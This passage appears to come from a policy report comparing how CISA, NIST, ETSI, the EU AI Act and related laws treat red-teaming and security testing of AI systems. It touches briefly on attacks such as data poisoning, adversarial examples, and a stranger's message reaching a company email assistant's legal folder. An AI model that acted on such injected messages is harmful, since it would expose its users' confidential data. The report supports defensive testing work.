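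The Therac-25 is good evidence that safety is not new to software testers. The argument that conventional software is also unpredictable is weaker. CISA cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can settle every nontrivial question about what programs do. The theorem doesn't make a given program behave randomly, and engineers do prove properties of particular programs. Developers can also correct a timing bug once they find it, whereas a language model varies its answers by design and may keep a weakness after being trained to remove it. CISA's post imposes no duties and barely addresses who should decide whether an answer is biased or cruel.

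NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary guide that organisations use to manage security risk. On December 16, 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). It applies the framework to securing AI systems, using AI in defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The last two concern AI as a tool, so much of the profile would be relevant to a company with no AI product of its own.

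The profile is still a draft, and its name has become confusing. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page gives the project's status as "Reviewing Comments" and now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", but the document it links to still says "AI". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that a presidential order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to replace that term but left legal definitions unchanged. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still wrote "AI" in December. Both names refer to the same project, which readers can search for by number.

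NIST originally expected to follow the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile with the final version. Participants in the January workshop asked for consistent terms and more specific guidance, and raised AI attack surfaces as a theme. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May 2026, and in August *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) referred to "the next draft".

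NIST is also writing control overlays for AI, known as COSAiS. An overlay specifies which security controls from NIST's large catalogue to apply in a particular setting, and how. In 2025 NIST proposed separate overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. These could be more useful to a red team than the profile, because the catalogue already contains a control for red-team exercises, and an overlay could specify what the exercise should cover when the target is an agent.

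ETSI, a European standards body, goes further by setting requirements specifically for AI. These began as a technical specification in April 2025 and are now a full European standard, EN 304 223, with 13 principles covering a system from design to disposal. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is a law, and it regulates AI mainly according to its use and how capable it is.

| Framework | Force | What it asks of red-teaming | What it leaves out |
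|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's 2024 argument | None | Testing by third parties, as part of software testing | Any method or minimum standard |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary, in draft | The underlying framework asks organisations to learn from security tests and to handle vulnerability reports | Most harm unrelated to security |
| NIST's control overlays | In development; meant for organisations that use NIST's catalogue | The catalogue has controls for penetration tests and red-team exercises | Harms that security controls don't address |
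| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Security testing before release, preferably by independent testers with relevant skills; a published disclosure policy | Bias, bad advice and other harm without an attack |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models | A general duty to red-team other AI products |

The AI Act separates two duties that a joint exercise would combine. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce that risk, which includes harm to public health, fundamental rights and society. This is close to AI red-teaming in its broad sense. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack, which is close to ordinary cybersecurity. Both duties have applied since August 2025. The Act doesn't require one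 team to do both, or anyone to look for an attack that starts in the software and ends at the model.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to resist attempts to manipulate them, including data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It does not require red-teaming against these attacks. Most of the requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment.

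The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents, but this duty is much narrower than disclosing flaws. If a tester shows that a recruitment system could be manipulated but nobody has been harmed, there is usually no incident to report. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, is closer to security practice because it requires software manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure. It covers vulnerabilities in products, so it would help more with a search tool that leaks data than with a model that gives bad advice.

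The company's email assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, the duty to do adversarial testing falls on the model's supplier, and the ETSI and NIST documents are voluntary. None of the five obliges the company to check whether a stranger's message can reach the legal folder. But if the company handles personal data in Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation already expects it to test its security measures regularly where the risk warrants it, with no exception for software that contains a language model.
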